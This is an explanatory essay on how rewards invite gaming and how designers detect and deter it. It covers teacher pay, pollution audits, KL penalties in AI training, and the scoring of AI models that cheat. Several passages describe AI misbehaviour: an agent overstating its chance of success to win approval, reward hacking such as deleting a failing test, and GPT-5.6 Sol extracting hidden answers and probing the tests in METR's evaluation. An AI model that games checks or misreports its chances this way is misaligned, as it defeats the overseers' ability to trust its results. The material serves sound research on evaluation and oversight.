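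### Allowing for exaggeration when approving requests

A designer can sometimes make perfect decisions even when participants are free to exaggerate. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) studies an agent that reports how likely its planned action is to succeed, as an AI system might when asking to act without human review. The designer rewards the agent for accuracy and approves the action if the reported probability is high enough. The agent also values approval for its own sake, so it has a reason to overstate its chances.

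Suppose the reward for accuracy uses the Brier score, which penalises the agent by the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). An agent that believes the probability is p but reports r loses (r − p)² on average compared with an honest report. Suppose also that approval is worth 0.04 to the agent in the same units, and that the designer benefits from approving an action only if its chance of success is at least 0.6.

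If the designer approved every report of 0.6 or more, an agent with a true chance of 0.4 could reach the bar at a cost of exactly 0.04. All agents between 0.4 and 0.6 would get approvals they should not have. The designer should instead raise the bar to the report that an agent at the break-even point can only just afford:

0.6 + √0.04 = 0.8

| True chance of success | Cost of reporting 0.8 | What the agent reports | Decision |
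|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.5 | Refuse |
| 0.59 | 0.044 | 0.59 | Refuse |
| 0.61 | 0.036 | 0.8 | Approve |
| 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.8 | Approve |
| 0.9 | none needed | 0.9 | Approve |

Every agent with a chance between 0.6 and 0.8 reports 0.8, so reports are up to 0.2 too high, but the designer still makes the right decision in every case. If welfare means the results of the approved actions, no welfare is lost despite the large gap between the metric and welfare. The metric is less informative, because the designer can't tell a chance of 0.61 from one of 0.79, but this decision doesn't depend on the difference.

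To set the bar, the designer needs to know the break-even probability, the scoring rule, and how much the agent values approval relative to accuracy, but not how many agents are good or bad. Under a logarithmic score, the same break-even probability and value of approval give a bar of about 0.73. A designer who used 0.8 instead would wrongly refuse agents with chances between 0.6 and about 0.68.

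The value of approval is the hardest quantity to determine, especially for an AI system whose priorities come from its training. If approval were really worth 0.09, agents with chances as low as 0.5 would reach a bar of 0.8. If it were worth only 0.01, agents with chances between 0.6 and 0.7 would not try to reach it, and the designer would lose their useful actions.

The method also fails when approval is worth too much. In this example, a break-even agent loses only 0.16 by reporting complete certainty. If approval is worth 0.32, no bar will keep out every agent below 0.6. The designer can then approve a random half of the reports of 1 and reject all other reports, which reduces the expected value of approval to 0.16. This still denies approval to all bad actions, but also to half the good ones.

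Anyone else who relies on the reported number will be misled. Lovén and Tarkoma give the example of a doctor who reads a triage score directly, for whom a reported 0.8 should mean a probability of 0.8. Their analysis also covers only a single decision with one reported probability, whereas a deployed AI system reports many things repeatedly.

If agents compete for a fixed number of approvals, the designer cannot set the threshold for approval in advance, because it depends on what the other agents report. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines constructed cases in which an agent just misses selection but could qualify by exaggerating. With no reward for accuracy, exaggeration was the best choice in every case. Adding a Brier score reduced this to 28 per cent of cases. That score penalises a small exaggeration only slightly, while the exaggeration can win the whole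 benefit of selection. The paper's own mechanism, which also makes a deduction for that benefit, reduced the share to zero, provided the platform had calculated the benefit correctly.

### Linear, threshold and rank rewards

A threshold suits the approval problem, where the decision is yes or no, better than it suits a school, where every pupil's progress matters. Suppose a teacher expects three pupils to score 35, 58 and 80, and the school pays a bonus for each pupil who reaches 60. Raising the middle pupil's score by two points earns a bonus, while the same improvement in either of the others earns nothing extra.

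Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach found this pattern in a 2010 study of Chicago schools. After officials began judging schools by the number of pupils who reached a set standard, scores rose among pupils in the middle of the range but not among the weakest.

A linear reward pays the same for every extra point, so it gives no reason to favour pupils near a boundary. But it requires a point to mean the same thing for all pupils and from one year to the next. Test designers usually achieve this by keeping the format stable and repeating some questions, which makes drilling easier. Whoever sets the reward also has to decide how much a point is worth and cannot know the total cost in advance.

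Rank rewards don't need a common scale because they use only the order of the scores. Gadi Barlevy and Derek Neal (2012) proposed one called *pay for percentile*.

1. Group each pupil with pupils at other schools who had similar results at the start of the year.
2. At the end of the year, find the percentage of that group whom the pupil has overtaken.
3. Average these percentages over the teacher's class, and pay a bonus in proportion.

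If the three pupils finish ahead of 70, 40 and 55 per cent of their groups, the teacher's average is 55. The bonus rises when any pupil moves up their group's ranking, even a weak pupil with no chance of passing. The average over all teachers is always about 50, so the designer knows the total cost. Because the test needs no common scale, the questions and format can change completely every year.

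Barlevy and Neal show that, under certain conditions, the right bonus leads teachers to allocate their effort efficiently. One condition is that comparisons are fair, so a teacher with 60 pupils and no books should not compete with one who has 20 pupils and a library. But the scheme is still a contest, so if the questions are predictable and every teacher drills, the average stays at 50 and the effort is wasted, as with the two schools competing for a grant.

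Trials have had mixed results on whether the extra complexity is worthwhile. Prashant Loyalka and colleagues (2019) compared three schemes in 216 schools in western China. Teachers on pay for percentile got better results than those paid for their class's average score or average gain, and pupils of all levels benefited. But in Tanzania, Isaac Mbiti, Mauricio Romero and Youdi Schipper (2023) found that a simpler scheme worked at least as well. It paid teachers for each of several skill levels a pupil reached, so most pupils had a level within reach. Teachers may also find it easier to respond to a target they can see than to a ranking of their pupils against others they have never met.

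### Why two teacher-pay trials disagree

In the late 1990s, a Kenyan programme offered prizes to teachers at 50 schools, chosen at random from 100. Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer (2010) report that pupils at these schools did better on the exams that determined the prizes, but not on exams that carried no reward. Teachers were absent as often as before and set no more homework, but they held more exam preparation sessions. More pupils also sat the exams, because the prize formula penalised schools for those who did not.

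Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman (2011) obtained a much better result in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. They compared 200 schools that offered bonuses with 100 that did not. After two years, pupils at the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language. They did better on both routine questions and questions that required understanding. They were also ahead in science and social studies, which earned no bonus.

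The amount of money probably explains little of the difference. The Indian bonuses averaged about 3 per cent of annual pay. The Kenyan prizes were worth about 2 to 4 per cent of annual pay (21 to 43 per cent of a month's salary), although only about half the schools won one. Attendance does not explain the difference either, since Indian teachers were absent as often as before. But those present reported teaching more, including extra classes.

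The way the reward was structured is a more likely cause. Kenyan schools competed for a limited number of prizes, which went to every teacher of the relevant grades at a winning school. A school far from winning had little reason to try harder, and each teacher could benefit from colleagues' work. In India, the bonus rose steadily with pupils' gains above 5 percentage points. Sharing cannot be the whole explanation, because the half of Indian bonus schools that also shared bonuses among teachers did as well as the others in the first year, though they fell behind in the second. But Indian schools are small, so each teacher had more influence on the shared result.

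The tests also differed. The Kenyan programme used the existing district exams, whose style teachers knew, while the Indian researchers commissioned tests that deliberately included unfamiliar questions. So in the two-activity example's terms, a unit of drilling probably added less to the Indian metric. Together the trials show that rewards of similar size can lead to drilling in one place and learning in another, but they differed in too many ways to tell how much each difference mattered.

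### Penalising distance from a reference model

AI developers often weaken a reward by penalising a model for moving away from a *reference policy*, usually a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. Training then maximises

average score − λ × KL divergence from the reference

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If training finds the best solution, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

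old probability × e^(score / λ)

Doubling λ has the same effect as halving every score, so 1/λ acts as the reward strength s. Suppose 50 per cent of a model's answers are careful, 49 per cent are careless and 1 per cent are misleading. Careful answers score 1, careless answers 0 and misleading answers 3, while their welfare values are 1, 0 and −1 respectively.

| Penalty λ | Misleading answers | Average M | Average W |
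|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1% | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 3% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 49% | 1.92 | −0.04 |
| 0.25 | 98% | 2.97 | −0.97 |

A strong penalty lets the model shift from careless to careful answers while misleading ones remain rare. As the penalty weakens, misleading answers become more common because they score highly. The penalty doesn't correct the scores, so misleading answers still score higher than careful ones. In Gao and colleagues' experiments with a gold reward model, the penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

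The penalty is least reliable against rare, large errors in the score. If the reference model uses a trick once in a million answers, the penalty for using it every time is only 13.8λ, because 13.8 is the natural logarithm of a million. With λ = 1, a trick that scores 20 points more than anything else appears in almost every answer. With λ = 2, it appears in about 2 per cent of answers. Thomas Kwa and colleagues proved in 2024 that if the errors have a heavy enough tail, a model can get an arbitrarily high score while staying close to the reference model and being no more useful than it. The reward models they examined seemed to have lighter tails, so the result is mainly a warning about other metrics.

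An agent that takes many steps can also do harm while incurring little penalty, because the penalty measures how unusual its actions are, not how harmful they are. For example, deleting a failing test may take only one unlikely command among a thousand ordinary ones. Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan (2025) argue that developers should compare the situations an agent reaches, not only the actions it chooses. In their experiments, including simulated traffic control and insulin dosing, this prevented reward hacking more effectively than the usual penalties based on actions. Penalties based on situations are harder to calculate because the developer must estimate how often the agent reaches each one.

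A penalty can also fail because of a programming error. Yunhao Tang and Rémi Munos showed in 2025 that several open-source projects calculated the penalty's effect on training incorrectly. The program may then report the distance from the reference accurately while doing little or nothing to limit it. Developers can check for this error by training with a very large λ, which should leave the model almost unchanged.

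Even a correctly calculated penalty can be too strong for the task. A model learning to solve hard mathematics problems may need to write long chains of reasoning that the reference would almost never produce. DAPO, a 2025 method for training such models, removes the penalty for this reason. Doing so was less risky because a program checked the final answers, which leaves fewer errors to exploit than a learned score. ProRL, also from 2025, keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model. Training can then continue for longer, but the penalty no longer limits the total distance from the original. If the model has already learned a trick by the time of a reset, the new reference includes it, and the penalty no longer discourages it.

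The right λ therefore depends on how accurate the score is. Developers can use Aouad and colleagues' logarithmic rule to relax the penalty as they collect more human comparisons, but the rule doesn't give a starting value. They still need an unrewarded measure to check whether a given penalty is strong enough.

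## Detecting gaming and penalising it

A penalty for moving away from a reference model applies to every unusual answer, including the good ones. A designer who can identify gaming can penalise it alone and keep a strong reward for honest work. But participants usually hide their gaming, and anyone who searches for it will sometimes accuse honest participants.

### Traces in the data

Rewarding participants for reaching a threshold often leaves unusually few scores just below it and unusually many at or just above it. Suppose schools receive a bonus for scoring at least 30, and past results suggest that about 10 schools should have each whole-number score around that mark. If the designer finds 2 schools at 28, 2 at 29 and 26 at 30, about 16 schools have probably moved up to get the bonus. The counts don't show how, because a school can get from 29 to 30 by teaching a little more or by drilling.

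A second, independent measurement can show whether reported figures have been gamed. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For particulates, 73 per cent of the auditors' readings lay between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal limit. When independent technicians measured the pollution without warning, only 19 per cent of their readings fell in that range. The technicians found 59 per cent of readings above the limit, compared with 7 per cent in the auditors' reports. Without the second measurement, the auditors' readings could have meant that the plants were cleaning their emissions just enough to comply, or that the government had chosen a limit they could only just meet.

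The technicians also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper for an auditor to write down a figure just under the limit than to measure properly, even at a clean plant.

Timing can also be a clue to gaming. If pupils' scores jump in one year and fall back in the next, the pupils may never have learned the material. But participants can use timing to hide it. The operators of the Gujarat plants knew when the auditors were coming, so they could run their pollution controls just for that day. Comparing results from announced and unannounced visits would reveal this.

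### Cheating teachers in Chicago

Individual answers can give away more than the total score. Each spring, about 100,000 pupils in Chicago's public schools took a test that determined which schools went on probation and which pupils had to attend summer school. The economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for signs that teachers or other staff had changed pupils' answers or told them what to write. They first estimated how likely each pupil was to give each answer, using earlier test results and the pupil's background. They then looked for classes with unexpected patterns:

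- many pupils gave identical answers to a run of consecutive questions;
- pupils' answers matched unusually closely over the whole test;
- answers matched closely on a few questions but not on the rest;
- pupils got hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) compared suspicious answer patterns in Chicago classrooms with test scores that jumped and then fell back. The two were unrelated in most classes, but these swings were much more common in the classes with the most suspicious answers. Jacob and Levitt attributed the excess to cheating. They estimate that serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5 per cent of the city's elementary classrooms each year, and that its frequency responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives.

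The head of Chicago's schools then invited Jacob and Levitt to choose classrooms for a retest. In the retest, reported in *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002), 117 classes took a different version of the test three or four weeks after the original. Specially trained staff ran it and guarded the answer sheets. The sample included classes with large gains but no suspicious answers, and others chosen at random. The table shows reading results, except for the random group, whose results combine reading and mathematics. A typical pupil gains about 15 points a year.

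| Type of class | Classes | Gain on original test | Change on retest | Remaining gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers and large gain | 39 | 28.8 | −16.2 | 12.6 |
| Suspicious answers, no unusual gain | 20 | 16.6 | −8.8 | 7.8 |
| Anonymous accusation | 4 | 26.2 | −6.8 | 19.4 |
| Large gain, no suspicious answers | 17 | 20.6 | +0.5 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random | 24 | 14.5 | −2.3 | 12.2 |

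On the retest, the most suspicious classes lost more than a year's progress, while comparison classes with large gains but ordinary answers lost nothing. Pupils may have made less effort because they knew the retest didn't count, and unusually high scores tend to fall on a second test. But if these were the main reasons, the comparison classes should have shown similar drops. None of the 17 comparison classes lost more than 7 points in reading, whereas over 80 per cent of the most suspicious classes did.

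The retest also showed that the four patterns were not equally useful, although Jacob and Levitt had originally given them equal weight. Classes in the most suspicious 1 per cent for getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong lost about 10 extra points, roughly as much as the other three patterns predicted together. Identical blocks of answers predicted a drop of only about 3 points. A designer can use confirmed cases in the same way to improve the weights, although Jacob and Levitt's estimates come from a sample with an unusually high share of suspected cheats.

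This method is suited to finding altered answers. It would probably miss a school that drilled its pupils on the usual types of question, because drilling would raise their scores on both versions of the test. Detecting drilling requires an unrewarded measure that differs more from the original test.

After the retest, the city investigated 29 classrooms. Jacob and Levitt knew of only one case in the previous decade in which the city had disciplined anyone for this kind of cheating. A teacher who cheated before 2002 was therefore unlikely to be disciplined, even when the evidence was obvious.

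### How large a fine must be

The two-activity example shows how large a penalty has to be. At a reward strength of s = 1, each unit of drilling earns the school 4. If the designer imposes an expected fine of φ for each unit, the school will choose

drilling = 4 − φ

An expected fine of 4 per unit therefore ends drilling. If the designer audits 10 per cent of schools and an audit always reveals drilling, the actual fine has to be 40, because 0.1 × 40 = 4. If audits find only half of the drilling, the fine has to be 80.

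| Fine per unit, with 10% of schools audited | Drilling | M | W | Net welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 25 | 9 | −3.5 |
| 20 | 2 | 17 | 9 | 2.5 |
| 40 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 4.5 |

Net welfare excludes the fine, the reward and the cost of the audits. With a fine of 40, net welfare is as high as if the designer could dictate the school's effort. Half that fine brings three quarters of the benefit, because the school first gives up the last units of drilling, which are the most burdensome.

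The fine has to grow with the reward, so a designer who cannot impose a large enough fine should also weaken the reward. If the law allows a fine of at most 20 per unit, the best reward strength is 0.68, which gives a net welfare of 3.78, compared with the 1.62 available without a fine.

A school that drilled 4 units would owe 160, although an honest school earns a reward of only 9. Many participants could not pay that much. Suppose the harshest penalty available is to withhold the whole reward from a school caught drilling. With a 10 per cent audit rate, the school's best plan is to teach 2.7 units and drill 3.6, which leaves it with 10.1 on average after effort, compared with 4.5 from honest teaching. The designer would have to audit 40 per cent of schools to make a school as well off teaching honestly as drilling.

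### False accusations

Even an accurate detector flags many innocent people if gaming is rare. Suppose 4 per cent of 7,000 classrooms cheat, and a screen flags 80 per cent of them along with 2 per cent of the honest ones. It will flag 224 classrooms that cheated and 134 that didn't, so more than a third of the flags are false. If a retest then confirms 90 per cent of the correct flags and 10 per cent of the false ones, about 6 per cent of the confirmed flags will be false. A designer should therefore use a statistical screen to decide whom to investigate, and base punishment on better evidence.

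False accusations do the most damage when they fall on good work, because teachers who fear an accusation may decide not to stand out. The Chicago screen looked for large gains as well as odd answers, so Jacob and Levitt expected its false accusations to fall mostly on classes that had really made large gains. In mathematics, the most strongly suspected classes still had an average gain of 19.3 points after the retest, compared with a city average of 16.9 on the original test.

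Suppose auditors in the two-activity example always recognise drilling but sometimes mistake teaching for it. If m is the share of teaching they misjudge, an expected fine of 4 per unit of drilling also imposes an expected fine of 4m per unit of teaching. At s = 1, the school will then choose

teaching = 3 − 4m

| Share of teaching mistaken for drilling | Teaching | W |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 |
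| 5% | 2.8 | 8.4 |
| 25% | 2 | 6 |
| 50% | 1 | 3 |
| 75% | 0 | 0 |

Auditing more schools and reducing the fine in proportion would not change how schools behave, because both expected fines would stay the same. The designer could make up for the fines' discouraging effect on teaching by strengthening the reward. If auditors misjudge 25 per cent of teaching, a reward strength of 1.5 would restore teaching to 3 units. But the fine for drilling would have to rise from 40 to 60, and a school that never drilled would lose a third of its reward in fines on average.

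False accusations can also drive honest schools out of the scheme if the designer imposes one fixed fine on any school it finds guilty, and honest schools face the same risk of a false accusation however much they teach. Doing 4 units of drilling earns a school 16 and costs it 8 in effort, for a gain of 8. If auditors visit 10 per cent of schools and make no mistakes, a fine of 80 removes that gain. Suppose instead that, among the schools they visit, they find guilty 80 per cent of those that drill and 30 per cent of the honest ones. Drilling then raises a school's chance of a fine from 3 to 8 per cent, and the fine must be 8 / 0.05 = 160 to remove the gain. An honest school would lose 4.8 on average from false accusations, which is more than the 4.5 it earns from teaching after effort, so it will leave the scheme if it can.

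### Deterring gaming without deterring cooperation

Auditors can also mistake useful cooperation for gaming. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) looks for a penalty that deters gaming but permits cooperation. In federated learning, organisations such as hospitals train a shared AI model without handing over their data. They might usefully share information to calibrate their equipment, but an auditor might mistake the resulting similarity for collusion.

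In the paper's model, a participant's payoff is its gain minus the sanction multiplied by its exposure, the expected rate at which the platform detects violations. Compared with working honestly alone, gaming stops being worthwhile when the extra sanctions cancel the gain. The same is true of cooperation. This gives two thresholds:

lowest sanction that deters gaming = gain from gaming / extra exposure from gaming

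highest sanction that permits cooperation = gain from cooperation / extra exposure from cooperation

If there are several ways to game the metric, the sanction has to deter the most tempting one. Kim and colleagues define the upper threshold as the highest sanction at which at least one useful form of cooperation survives, so other useful forms may disappear at lower sanctions.

The lowest sanction that deters gaming can exceed the highest one that permits cooperation, although they claim to prove that it never does. A designer therefore cannot always find a suitable sanction. Suppose gaming is worth 10 to a participant and adds 0.1 to its exposure, while cooperation is worth 1 and also adds 0.1, through false flags. Deterring gaming requires a sanction of 10 / 0.1 = 100, but cooperation survives only up to 1 / 0.1 = 10.

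| Sanction | Payoff from honest work alone | Payoff from cooperation | Payoff from gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 50 | 0 | −4 | 5 |
| 150 | 0 | −14 | −5 |

A sanction of 50 removes the reason to cooperate but leaves the reason to game. The example meets the paper's conditions if gaming raises the metric and lowers welfare while cooperation raises welfare. Honest work is less exposed to the sanction than gaming is, and cooperation is worthwhile when there is no sanction. The error is in the last step of the proof, where the paper claims that a range of suitable sanctions exists but allows that range to be empty. If it is empty, the sanction that deters cooperation can be smaller than the one needed to deter gaming.

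The upper threshold can also be infinite, contrary to the paper's claim. If cooperation causes no extra flags, no sanction, however large, will discourage cooperation, which is the best case for the designer.

When deterring gaming takes a larger sanction than cooperation can survive, changing the sanction cannot help, and the designer needs a better detector. In the example, suppose improved audits raise the extra exposure from gaming to 0.5 and cut the extra exposure from cooperation to 0.02. A sanction of 20 then deters gaming, and cooperation survives sanctions up to 50. The designer should estimate both thresholds before raising the sanction. Kim and colleagues suggest estimating them from the rate of detected incidents and from how participation responds to sanctions.

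### Who does the measuring

Gujarat could already close a plant that broke the pollution limits, cut off its electricity, or withdraw the licence of an auditor who filed false reports. It used its powers against plants quite often, and had disconnected about 10 per cent of those in the study from electricity or water in the previous year. But these penalties depended on honest measurements, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the estimated cost of taking and analysing all the samples, so auditors were probably skipping some of them.

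Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a reform over two years. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. Independent technicians repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning.
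4. In the second year, auditors' fees ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well their readings matched the technicians'.

Near the end of the second year, technicians took comparable readings in both groups.

| | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Technicians' particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
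| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement can't be due only to better auditors joining the scheme. Because the experiment tested the four changes together, it doesn't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses mattered, but the researchers had not randomised that change separately.

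The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants in the ordinary system. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was small and uncertain. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the ordinary system, and limiting the influence of the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

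The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The dirtiest plants cut pollution the most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. But many remained above the limit, so the compliance rate did not reflect most of the reform's benefit.

China took local officials out of the measurement of air pollution. Its central government relied on cities to report their own pollution until 2014, when it introduced an automatic monitoring programme (American Economic Association, *Automating air pollution monitoring*, 2022). *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) made 654 comparisons of reported pollution just before and just after the day of a switch to automatic monitoring. A new monitor doesn't change actual pollution, so a sudden change in the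 reported figures on the day it starts working is evidence of earlier misreporting.

Reported levels of PM₁₀, particles up to 10 micrometres across, rose by 35 per cent immediately after the switch to automatic monitoring and stayed higher. If the automatic readings were correct, the old reports had left out about a quarter of the pollution. Greenstone and colleagues found more underreporting in poorer cities and in those with dirtier air. The 35 per cent rise is a correction to the reports, so it can't show whether the air became cleaner. Online searches for face masks and air filters increased after the switch, which suggests that false reports had led people to protect themselves too little.

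Automated monitoring prevents anyone from writing down a false number, but someone could tamper with a monitor or clean the air only around it. The designer still needs occasional independent readings from places that participants cannot predict.

### Scoring a model that cheats

An evaluator who catches an AI model cheating has to decide how the cheating should affect its score. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that used a set of software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon. This is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model can complete half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would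 use to check its work.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. Discarding the attempts left it with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably. METR judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing models.

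The rule for handling detected gaming also affects the ranking. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the 11.3-hour estimate puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Either of the other two estimates would put it far ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. The rule is therefore part of the metric, and an evaluator should choose it before seeing the results.

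This case also raises the question of who controls the measurement. OpenAI gave METR access to the model, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR says the review did not alter its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Some evaluators now measure how often AI models cheat. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports results from CheatBench, a benchmark by the Center for AI Safety, in which the chance of cheating ranged from 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 per cent for Grok. Mantas Mazeika, one of its creators, says that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating. METR also believes that the wording of a task can affect the rate, so such figures describe a model's behaviour under particular instructions. If participants are rewarded for passing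 a detector, the detector becomes another metric that they can game.

A model's score depends on how the evaluator counts the tasks on which it cheated. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, fails 20 and cheats on 30, and the evaluator detects all the cheating. Its score is 50 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 71 per cent if the evaluator discards those tasks and 80 per cent if cheating counts as success. Counting cheating as failure underestimates the model's ability if it could have solved some of the 30 tasks honestly. Discarding them assumes that they were no harder than the rest, but a model may well cheat most on tasks it can't otherwise solve.

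The rules also create different incentives if a developer uses them in training or wants a high published score. If the evaluator discards cheating attempts, a model can raise its score by being caught. In the example, if the model also cheated on the 20 tasks it would have failed, the evaluator would discard those too, and the score would rise to 100 per cent.

Scoring detected cheating attempts as failures doesn't deter a model from cheating on a task it would fail anyway. If the task is worth one mark and the evaluator catches 80 per cent of attempts, cheating still earns 0.2 marks on average. Deducting a quarter of a mark for each detected attempt would cancel this gain, because 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, but the total score would then reflect both ability and honesty. An evaluator who needs to know what the model can do should close the loophole, run the task again and report the number of cheating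 attempts separately.
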